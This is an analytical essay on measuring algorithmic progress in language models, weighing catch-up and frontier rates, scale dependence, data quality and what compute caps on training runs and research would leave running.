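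The 2024 estimate also left out post-training. The newer indices score finished models, so they include gains from post-training, but the compute figures beside the scores mostly cover pre-training. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of his models, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. If he is right, leaving out post-training compute hardly matters for most of the models.

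Compute used after training is a bigger problem. Scher took each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, so a model that uses far more computation on each answer looks like one that was trained more efficiently. He considers this a minor issue for catastrophic risks because a single harmful task costs little, and he cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. But for tasks that models can only just do economically, the running cost can determine whether anyone uses models for them.

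Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes later models look more capable than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks for which AI companies had published results with their scores on benchmarks for which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two months of progress at the recent pace, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about deliberate tuning, but it does not rule out training data that contains the test questions, or progress concentrated in whatever is easy to test.

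All the recent estimates rest on few models. The 6x figure depends on twelve Llama models, and the threshold method can produce a trend from three or fewer. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, so a line through those two models implies that algorithms improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that MIRI's results had the same weakness. He suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, drove the results, because a developer that uses extra compute to make up for poor methods sets a record that others can easily beat. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. Shah conceded that he had been wrong about the cause but still considered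 the method unreliable because its answers vary so widely. He agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress.

Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that scored about 66 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the model that scored 65 with the least compute would use around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, twenty times less. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, about thirteen times less, and expected this measure to exaggerate true catch-up progress. That date has passed, so anyone with compute estimates for the past year's models can check both forecasts, provided they use the index as it stood in 2025.

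### The objection that laboratories differ

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem with the 2024 estimate. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory have equally good algorithms in any given year. In fact, algorithms differ between laboratories, and laboratories probably choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. The fit will then attribute to data some of the gains that came from algorithms, or the reverse.

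The error can go in either direction. The firms with the best algorithms may also have the largest datasets, which makes data look more useful than it is and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. But a firm with excellent algorithms may see no need for a huge dataset because it is already ahead of its competitors, which makes data look less useful and the estimate too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With true progress set at 45% per year, the estimate was 16.5% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

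One piece of evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping algorithms the same give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year / β, a β nine times larger would make the rate about nine times smaller.

This factor of nine applies to the growth rate, so we divide the logarithm of 3x by nine, which turns 3x per year into about 1.13x. The compute requirement would then halve about every six years instead of every eight months, and a thousandfold gap between a cap and a dangerous capability would take more than fifty years to close.

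Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. His equations also suggest that selection cannot explain the whole difference. The total yearly fall in loss is fixed by the data, so attributing more of it to larger datasets leaves less to attribute to better algorithms. With β at 0.37, datasets growing by more than about 12% a year would account for the entire fall, and algorithms would have made no progress or got worse. Language-model datasets grew far faster than that between 2012 and 2023. Something besides selection must therefore be wrong with the fitted β, which Ho and colleagues attributed to the size of the models in their dataset.

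The objection shows that the interval of 5 to 14 months leaves out a large source of error, but not that the true rate is a ninth of the estimate. Ho has called the objection potentially devastating for his own paper. The *Rosetta Stone* method avoids some of the problem by estimating k within families of models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or historical cases in which something unrelated to algorithm quality changed how much compute a laboratory had.

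### How steady the rate has been

The fitted formulas assume a constant rate, so they are not evidence that progress is steady. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models to estimate each year separately, and they warned readers against concluding that the pace had been constant. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as the main version, so the data were not enough to settle which form progress took.

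The results suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls at different rates for different levels, which the threshold method allows for. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how long this compute took to halve for five levels of ImageNet accuracy. The last column converts their figures into yearly factors.

| Accuracy to match | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
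| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.7 months | about 250,000x |

The halving time changes by a factor of more than ten between the easiest and the hardest threshold. Old methods can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so newer methods save little. Old methods may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, so any method that reaches it looks like an enormous improvement. But most of the difference comes from the last row, at the edge of what the best models could do. From 60% to 84%, the yearly factor stays between 2.9x and 4.7x.

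Language models show less of a pattern. MIRI's threshold with the slowest progress, 2x per year, is close to the threshold with the fastest, 30,000x, and the two highest bands in the *Rosetta Stone* analysis both gave 2x. With so few models in each band, noise probably accounts for most of the variation. This makes it difficult to design a cap, because a dangerous capability nobody has reached is a harder target than any in the table and has no measured slope.

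Progress also comes in steps of uneven size. Ho and Arden Berg found that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics tests. At 3x per year, that is about two years of progress from one change in how developers train models. Ho and colleagues calculated that the Chinchilla scaling laws reduced the compute needed at frontier scale by 2x to 4x. According to Tom Davidson and others, individual post-training techniques have typically brought gains equivalent to 5x to 30x more compute.

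Algorithmic progress has been uneven in older fields of computing too. A survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, found that about half of all families of algorithms had improved little or not at all, while the rest had often improved as fast as hardware or faster. An average over many methods can look smooth even if no single method improves smoothly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that steady growth in compute may also have smoothed the trend.

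The broadest evidence of a change of pace comes from the capability scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of frontier models and estimated from the data where the lines met. The break came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, found a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time of that length fell from about seven months to about four.

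The break is less certain than it looks. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The speed-up they measured in the real data also fell just short of their criterion of a twofold change. METR's separate measure makes a real acceleration more likely, though both measures follow many of the same models, and both would have picked up the arrival of reasoning models later in 2024.

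### Why a capability index cannot isolate the algorithmic part

If the index rose twice as fast after April 2024, algorithms did not necessarily improve twice as fast. In the formula C = k × ln(F) + b, capability can rise because developers used more compute, because their methods improved, or because each increase in compute raised capability by more, and the index measures only the combined effect.

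Suppose compute grew 4.5x per year both before and after the break. Subtracting its contribution from each growth rate leaves the part due to algorithms, whose size depends on k.

| Value of k | Algorithmic progress before April 2024 | Algorithmic progress after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 4.2x per year | 69x per year |
| 0.168 (average) | 1.8x per year | 13x per year |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 1.3x per year | 7x per year |

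The same index could also have come from no change in algorithmic progress. With k at its average value, compute growth of about 33x per year after the break would explain the whole acceleration. Nobody thinks training compute grew that quickly, but the conclusion about algorithmic progress still depends on compute data that the index does not contain and that companies increasingly keep private.

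*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress to the way economists measure productivity growth, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Algorithmic progress is likewise measured as the rise in capability that extra training compute does not explain. The estimate therefore includes the effects of everything the researcher failed to measure, such as better data, longer reasoning when the model answers, unreported post-training compute and tuning to benchmarks.

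A remainder also cannot show what would happen if compute stopped growing. The usual model sets capability equal to effective compute, C = A × T, where T is training compute. (Here C is on a scale proportional to compute, unlike the logarithmic index above.) The paper contrasts this with a deliberately extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

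If A and T start equal and both grow 4x per year, capability grows 16x per year in both models. Dividing that by the growth in compute gives algorithmic progress of 4x per year in both. If a law then freezes compute, the usual model predicts that capability will grow 4x per year, while the alternative predicts that it will stop growing. Even a perfectly accurate capability index from the years before the freeze could not be used to determine which model is right.

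### Which rate suits which question

Forecasts of when smaller developers will reproduce an existing capability should use a catch-up rate. The evidence since 2023 supports a rate between 10x and 20x per year, and MIRI's interval of 2x to 200x fairly represents the uncertainty. A figure nearer the low end makes sense if the original developer doesn't give others access to its model, because they then can't train on its outputs.

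Forecasts of frontier progress should use a slower rate than forecasts of catch-up. With no new restrictions, 6x to 10x per year is a reasonable central estimate if post-training is included, and Ho's interval of 2x to 50x is a better guide to the uncertainty than any single study's. At the rates in that interval, closing a thousandfold gap would take between 1.8 and 10 years. Catch-up rates should not be used to calculate frontier effective compute. Multiplying 20x by compute growth of 4.5x would imply that the frontier advances 90x per year, but much of the 20x comes from cheaper ways to reach capabilities that the frontier has already passed.

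The commonly cited rate of 3x per year describes pre-training between 2012 and 2023. It suits questions about how efficiently models learn to predict text, but is probably too low for forecasting what finished models can do. Its statistical basis is also weaker than its popularity suggests. For the cost of using a model, the relevant figure is the 5x to 10x yearly fall in price, of which perhaps 3x comes from algorithms.

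For a cap or a freeze on compute, the choice of starting rate depends on whether somebody has already reached the capability. Both rates come from years when training compute was growing quickly, so they describe the pace of progress on the day the limit takes effect.

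## Separating new algorithms from larger training runs

A rate of algorithmic progress measured while training runs were growing can combine gains from new methods with gains from older methods whose benefits depend on scale. A cap on the size of training runs affects these two kinds of gains differently, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the trend came from each.

Lists of released models are a poor source for separating new algorithms from larger training runs. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues noted that they had too little data across different amounts of compute to analyse scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues, a team based mainly at MIT, instead trained old and new designs themselves. Because they chose how much compute each design received, they also avoided the problem Whitfill raised. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012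 and 2023 that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies.

### Testing new methods at a small scale

The MIT team began with ablations, each of which put one older component back into a modern model and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a target loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model predicts the next fragment of text about as well as if it were guessing among 200 equally likely options.

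| Modern component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each attention step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
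| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Earlier schedules | under 1.05x |

They also found that the papers introducing these methods generally claimed larger gains than later comparisons did.

Multiplying the separate gains overstates what the methods achieve together. The team built a "retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting four components at once. The product of the separate gains implied that the modern version would need 3.55x less compute than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33x less. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7x, but the measured gap was 7.9x. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than in a Model T, so testing parts one by one in this way overstates what each contributes.

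The measured figures also depend on the comparison method. The 1.33x and 7.9x come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Measuring the gaps from individual training runs gives 2.7x and 5.9x.

For changes they could not easily test, the team took estimates from other studies. They allowed about 2x for mixture-of-experts (a design that divides a model into many sub-networks and runs only a few on each piece of text), 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives about 76x, which is roughly 1/290 of 22,000x.

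Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran similar tests on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They call a method compute-independent if it helps at every scale. Three such methods together made the smaller model 3.5x more efficient and the larger one 1.8x. They conclude that models would keep improving even if the world's compute were frozen. They are probably right, but the gain fell by about half when the model's size about doubled, so it is hard to call these methods independent of compute.

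Two methods they class as compute-dependent moved the other way. Sparse attention, which lets a model use only some of the preceding text, had a gain of 0.52x in the small model and 0.96x in the larger one, going from harmful to roughly neutral. The tests covered only two model sizes, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger model takes roughly 600,000. The results suggest the direction of each effect but are weak evidence of its size.

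### How a larger run can look like a better algorithm

To look for scale dependence directly, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family:

L = E + q / C^α

L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the error that remains however much compute the developer uses, and q is a constant. The scaling exponent α measures how quickly the loss falls as compute rises. It was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Six years of refinements to the transformer hardly changed the exponent, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers raised it by about a third. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as the target loss gets lower, from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a lower threshold.

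A little algebra shows how this turns growth in compute into apparent algorithmic progress. A new method with compute C brings the loss to within q_new / C^α_new of its floor. The older method needs some larger amount, C_old, to get equally close:

q_old / C_old^α_old = q_new / C^α_new

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C_old / C = constant × C^(α_new / α_old − 1)

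If a new method starts with a 10x advantage at 10^22 FLOP and its exponent is 1.5 times the old one, its advantage grows as the square root of compute. When training runs grow 4.1x a year, the advantage roughly doubles every year (√4.1 ≈ 2.02).

| Year | Run size, no limit | Gain over the older method | Run size, frozen after year 1 | Gain over the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 | 10x | 10^22 | 10x |
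| 1 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 20x | 4.1 × 10^22 | 20x |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 41x | 4.1 × 10^22 | 20x |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 83x | 4.1 × 10^22 | 20x |

Nobody invents new algorithms in either case, but a formula that depends only on the date would show algorithmic progress of 2x per year in the unrestricted case and predict that it continues after the freeze.

The ratio of the measured exponents is 1.39 for the modern transformer and 1.33 for the retro one, both below the 1.5 in this example. The gain therefore grows as C^0.39 or C^0.33, so compute growth of 4.1x a year multiplies the gain by 1.6 to 1.7 each year.

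The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. The Chinchilla laws of 2022 showed that the Kaplan rule led to models that were too large and trained on too little data. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla equation was correct and calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. By their formula, the waste is almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, 1.9x at 10^21, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7x at 10^23.

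They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. At that size, switching from LSTMs to transformers under the Kaplan rule gives a 352x gain. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by 3.7 and the scale-invariant methods combined by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360x. The transformer switch and the Chinchilla correction, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

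The total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to a mix of data selection, text-splitting methods, smaller innovations they missed and errors in their exponents. An earlier version gave a total of 6,930x, and their abstract in the listing for ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives that number.

Over eleven years, 3,360x is about 2.1x per year. The team compares this with 2.83x from the 2024 study, but 22,000x over eleven years is only about 2.5x per year, so the two estimates are closer than that comparison suggests.

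### Why the rate depends on the baseline

Scale dependence also means that the same models can give very different rates of algorithmic progress, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. The developer's algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. It does not grow at all against an ordinary transformer, because they assume that mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2x efficiency gain. Against a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule, it barely changes around 10^19 FLOP and then rises faster and faster as training runs grow.

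All three rates are correct, but someone designing a cap needs the one measured against today's methods, because the designer starts from the compute that a dangerous capability would take with those methods. Progress measured against a 2012 design could continue at 63% a year without changing the compute required.

Scale dependence does less to explain rates measured by tracking a fixed capability. In those estimates, a later model matches an earlier one with less compute, so larger training runs cannot have produced the saving. The catch-up figures of 10x and 16x per year need some other explanation, such as better data, distillation or post-training.

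### How far the result extends

The main weakness is that the total of 3,360x is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. It applies at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10^17 FLOP used by the largest LSTMs tested. Anson Ho, writing about the first version in Epoch AI's newsletter, called the extrapolation heroic and pointed out that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

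A small error in the slope has a large effect over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x per year. When they held the constant q fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million, but this also changes the losses they had observed, so the first test is fairer. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

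The LSTM curve is probably the least reliable part of the evidence. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers but have not put similar effort into LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between them. The team notes that plain gradient descent long looked much worse than newer methods for training transformers, until another group found settings that nearly closed the difference. Earlier studies also reached different conclusions about whether architecture changes the slope. One found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition, while another found little difference among translation models.

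The estimate for mixture-of-experts is probably too low. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the LessWrong post announcing the paper, argued that the full advantage appears only when researchers tune the amount of data separately for each design. Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20, and both found that the gain increases with compute. At 7x, the total would be about 11,800x and the unexplained factor would shrink from 6.5 to under 2, which would strengthen the case for scale dependence.

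Forethought's comparison of growing runs with runs held at 10^18 FLOP used the paper's first version. Moving the current total up and down the retro transformer's curve gives gains of roughly 8,000x for growing runs and 150x for fixed ones, so the two doubling times stay about the same. The difference between them still depends on the same LSTM curve.

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) is an interview about a study of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. The study used regressions to attribute differences in performance to compute, advances shared across the field and individual companies' techniques. Scale alone explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and techniques mattered considerably more for models behind it. This fits the idea that the largest developers gain most from scale. But the study compares models whose developers chose how much compute to use,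 so Whitfill's objection applies to it too.

### The case that most of the gains come from data

Ho gives another reason to doubt that new algorithms explain the measured rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10x per year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, but the two designs are not very different. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he offers two explanations for this, scale dependence and better training data, and thinks both matter.

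*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Millidge says that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to evaluate models. He adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers.

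Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but he proposed an experiment that would supply some by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different data, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

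Over the whole period, better data gave a 12x gain and better model recipes gave 3.7x. Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding separate effects for data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a good deal. Multiplying them gives 44x, but the newest recipe on the newest data beat the oldest pair by only 1.57x per year, or about 15x over six years. Ablations overcounted in the same way.

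The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can still learn from lower-quality text. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering data helps less as compute grows, until it is better not to filter. But recipes may help more at scale than this experiment could show, because many of them are meant to keep large runs stable and within memory limits.

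The data explanation and the scale explanation partly concern different measurements. The 22,000x is a gain in predicting text, and data that resembles benchmark questions should raise benchmark scores much more than it improves general text prediction. Data also explains recent progress better than scale does. Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains come from scaling up old methods.

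Steven Byrnes tries to combine the two in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, though he stresses that he has no experience training language models. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have brought less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats data and methods that let models handle longer texts as separate, important sources of progress that he cannot quantify. Post-training methods such as reasoning belong in another category, because they mostly give models new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed to train old ones.

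Byrnes also separates out engineering work that makes a particular set of chips run faster. He thinks it might bring 20x over a careless first version and perhaps another 3x later, but it has a ceiling because chips can't run at more than 100% of their capacity. He suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of 4x per year counts some of this work twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40%, then engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone could call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but the company's growth in compute already includes it.

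As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost about $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a fall of roughly 600x. He suggests that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it. The total is still useful because it compares two real models at the same level of capability. Excluding his 6x for hardware, the cost fell by about 100x, or 1.9x per year.

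### What a cap on run size would remove

If scale dependence explains most of the trend, a cap on the size of training runs would slow progress but not stop it. A laboratory that already had the transformer in 2017 and was legally limited to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP per run would have gained 2.6x from scale-invariant methods and 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction by 2023, or about 9.6x in total. That is 1.5x per year, compared with 2.1x for the trend as Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct it.

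The large exception is another discovery like the transformer. Switching from LSTMs to transformers and following the Chinchilla laws gave a gain of about 1,300x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow a very large gain of that kind. The slower rate that Forethought calculated at 10^18 FLOP is therefore too optimistic a guide to real proposals, which would permit much larger runs. Under a high cap, the compute requirement might fall slowly for years and then drop by a factor of a hundred or more at once. The MIT team found only one architectural change of that size in the eleven years it studied, so nobody can say how likely another is during a pause.

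If better data explains most of the trend, a cap on the size of training runs would remove little of it. Developers could keep filtering text, paying experts to write examples and building practice environments, none of which requires a larger final run. Filtering may even help more at the sizes a cap allows. Patel and Han point out, however, that most of their datasets are selections from the same web crawl, which developers can refine only so far. Distillation can go further. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and a cap would stop developers from training new and larger ones.

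On Byrnes's account, core algorithmic gains and data gains would continue under a cap on the size of training runs. Engineering gains would continue too, but they would weaken only a cap on hardware, because the same chips would perform more operations each year, up to their ceiling. They wouldn't weaken a limit stated in FLOP, because they don't reduce the number of operations a model needs.

These accounts can be put on one scale using the gains each reports with run size or capability held fixed.

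| Evidence | Gain | Yearly factor | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, transformers at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 2017–2023 | 9.6x | 1.5x | 18 years |
| Byrnes, core learning algorithm since 2018 | 10x at most | 1.3x | 24 years |
| Byrnes, nanochat against GPT-2, learning algorithm and data only | 40x | 1.7x | 13 years |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 15x | 1.6x | 15 years |

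For pre-training under a run cap, the evidence supports 1.3x to 1.7x per year much better than it supports 3x, unless somebody finds a new architecture. The rows are not independent, since Byrnes took many of his figures from the MIT paper. They also cover published methods, and leading laboratories may be keeping better ones secret.

The larger omission is post-training, where nobody has comparable measurements. Forethought expects progress there to depend on scale because of how reinforcement learning on checkable answers works, which is the main way developers train reasoning models. A model has to succeed some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. If Forethought is right, a cap would slow post-training progress as well. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP might already allow models large enough for this training to work,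 and the rate of progress still possible for finished models could be well above the figures in the table.

Forethought also considers the opposite policy, in which governments let runs grow and try to hold back research. It cites *AI 2040*, a proposal under which the largest runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. Larger runs make research harder to hold back because the advantages of some new algorithms grow with scale. If nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100x at 2026 scale, so a researcher could hardly miss it.

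## Working out which research a cap leaves running

Under a cap on run size, the remaining gains depend on researchers continuing to find better methods and data. That research also needs compute, so a forecaster has to ask how much of it a cap would stop. This depends on how much compute the experiments use and on who is outside the cap, since a laboratory can use methods that others discovered.

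### What past innovations cost to develop

Barnett made the first systematic attempt to measure how much compute researchers use to develop new methods. He listed 36 pre-training innovations, however obscure, that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from each company's earlier models. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the best openly available models of their time, and both companies had described their training in detail.

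For each one, he estimated the total operations used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, including the comparison runs. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer paper comes to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, all on one machine with eight chips.

Nine of the 36 took almost no operations. Most of these spread a calculation over many chips or do the same arithmetic faster. The answer is mathematically identical, so researchers can check the method in a few steps without training a whole model. But they may need many chips. One 2021 method for splitting models across machines used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. A limit on total FLOP would barely affect this research, but a hardware cap could stop it.

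Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Limiting an actor to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In his list, the share ruled out varies considerably with the level of the cap and the age of the innovations.

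| Limit on total operations | Innovations still possible, of all 36 | Innovations still possible, of the 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 0 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 8 |

The tightest of these caps permits half of the innovations on the list and none from its last year. Among innovations that used a meaningful number of operations, operation counts grew 2.53x per year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x). Hardware capacity grew 2.14x per year (1.44x to 2.76x). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3x per year, so researchers were also spending more money on experiments. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

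However, the growth in compute used for research does not prove that the research needed it. Barnett found that papers whose researchers had more hardware used more operations, and a laboratory with ten thousand chips will test an idea at a larger scale partly because it can. Under a cap, researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. The last column of the table therefore probably exaggerates what a cap would have prevented in 2024, though nobody knows by how much.

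The result for hardware caps has a different weakness. Only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure, and none of those dates from 2024, so the result covers research only up to 2023. Of the 23, 14 needed no more than eight H100s' worth of chips, and 16 needed no more than 16 H100s' worth, the most that the MIRI treaty would allow outside monitored facilities.

Classifying innovations only as possible or impossible also ignores how long they would take. Under the monthly budget of 10^21 FLOP that Barnett gives as an example, a single actor could still have developed the 18 innovations that needed more than 10^21 FLOP, but each would have taken between six weeks and 32 years. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, would have taken 13 years. Several laboratories could divide the work if the rule allowed them to pool their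 budgets.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP on any single run would not have stopped any of the work on the list, because the most expensive entry used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments.

### What the list leaves out

Barnett counted only published experiments, which are a small part of what researchers ran. The count leaves out failed ideas and the earlier work that each innovation builds on. It often also leaves out the compute later used to confirm that a method works in a big model, because only some of the papers tested their method at large scale. Closed laboratories may do an entirely different kind of research.

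Because of these omissions, the estimates are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. Researchers with less compute would waste less of it, though, so the same research might have needed less compute than estimated.

Barnett's list covers only pre-training methods, and the omission of post-training matters more now than when he wrote. He noted that post-training generally used much less compute at the time, and warned that this might change. According to *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an October 2026 article in Hindustan Times, American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A cap that left pre-training research nearly untouched could still restrict experiments of this kind, and no one has made a similar list for them.

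The list also gives every innovation equal weight. The transformer probably brought the largest gain of any entry, but it took among the least compute, and every cap in the table would have allowed it. The Chinchilla scaling laws, the other large scale-dependent gain in the MIT reconstruction, took about 10^23 FLOP, so only the loosest cap would have allowed them. A cap that permits half of the innovations might therefore permit most of the gain or very little of it. Barnett suggests pairing the compute each method took with its compute-equivalent gain, but he did not have the data. His employer, MIRI, presents the paper as initial work. MIRI favours legal limits on research, which the finding supports, but the paper prints the whole list, so anyone can recount it under other assumptions.

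### Finding a method and benefiting from it

Sanderson and colleagues call a method compute-independent if it helps at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at a baseline amount of compute but helps a lot with more. They ran the small experiments already described and also estimated gains from the literature.

| Method | Estimated gain in training | Class |
|---|---|---|
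| Transformer | 20–50x | Compute-dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7–11x | Compute-dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7x | Compute-dependent |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | about 1x | Compute-dependent |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.7x | Compute-independent |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales numbers inside the network | 1.67x | Compute-independent |
| FlashAttention, which uses chip memory better | 1x in FLOP, 2–4x in speed | Compute-independent |

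Henry Josephson, one of the team, guessed in a guest article for Epoch AI that compute-dependent methods account for about 99% of the historical gain. The table supports a somewhat lower share of 86% to 89% on a logarithmic scale, since its entries multiply to 670x to 3,850x for the compute-dependent methods and 2.8x for the others. This nearly matches the 88% that the MIT team found for scale-dependent changes. However, multiplying separate gains overstates both totals, and the two studies share their largest item, the transformer.

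A cap would not necessarily stop nearly 90% of progress, because the classes describe the scale at which a method becomes useful, and Sanderson and colleagues point out that researchers may discover it in much smaller experiments. Their 20x gain for the transformer, for example, comes from a translation task on which the older system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train and the transformer took 3.3 × 10^18. These runs were some 13,000 and 300,000 times smaller than the 10^24 FLOP that the treaty would permit, so a cap at that level would not have prevented the discovery of the transformer or a large gain from it. The team places the largest gains from mixture-of-experts above 10^23 FLOP, much closer to the proposed limit.

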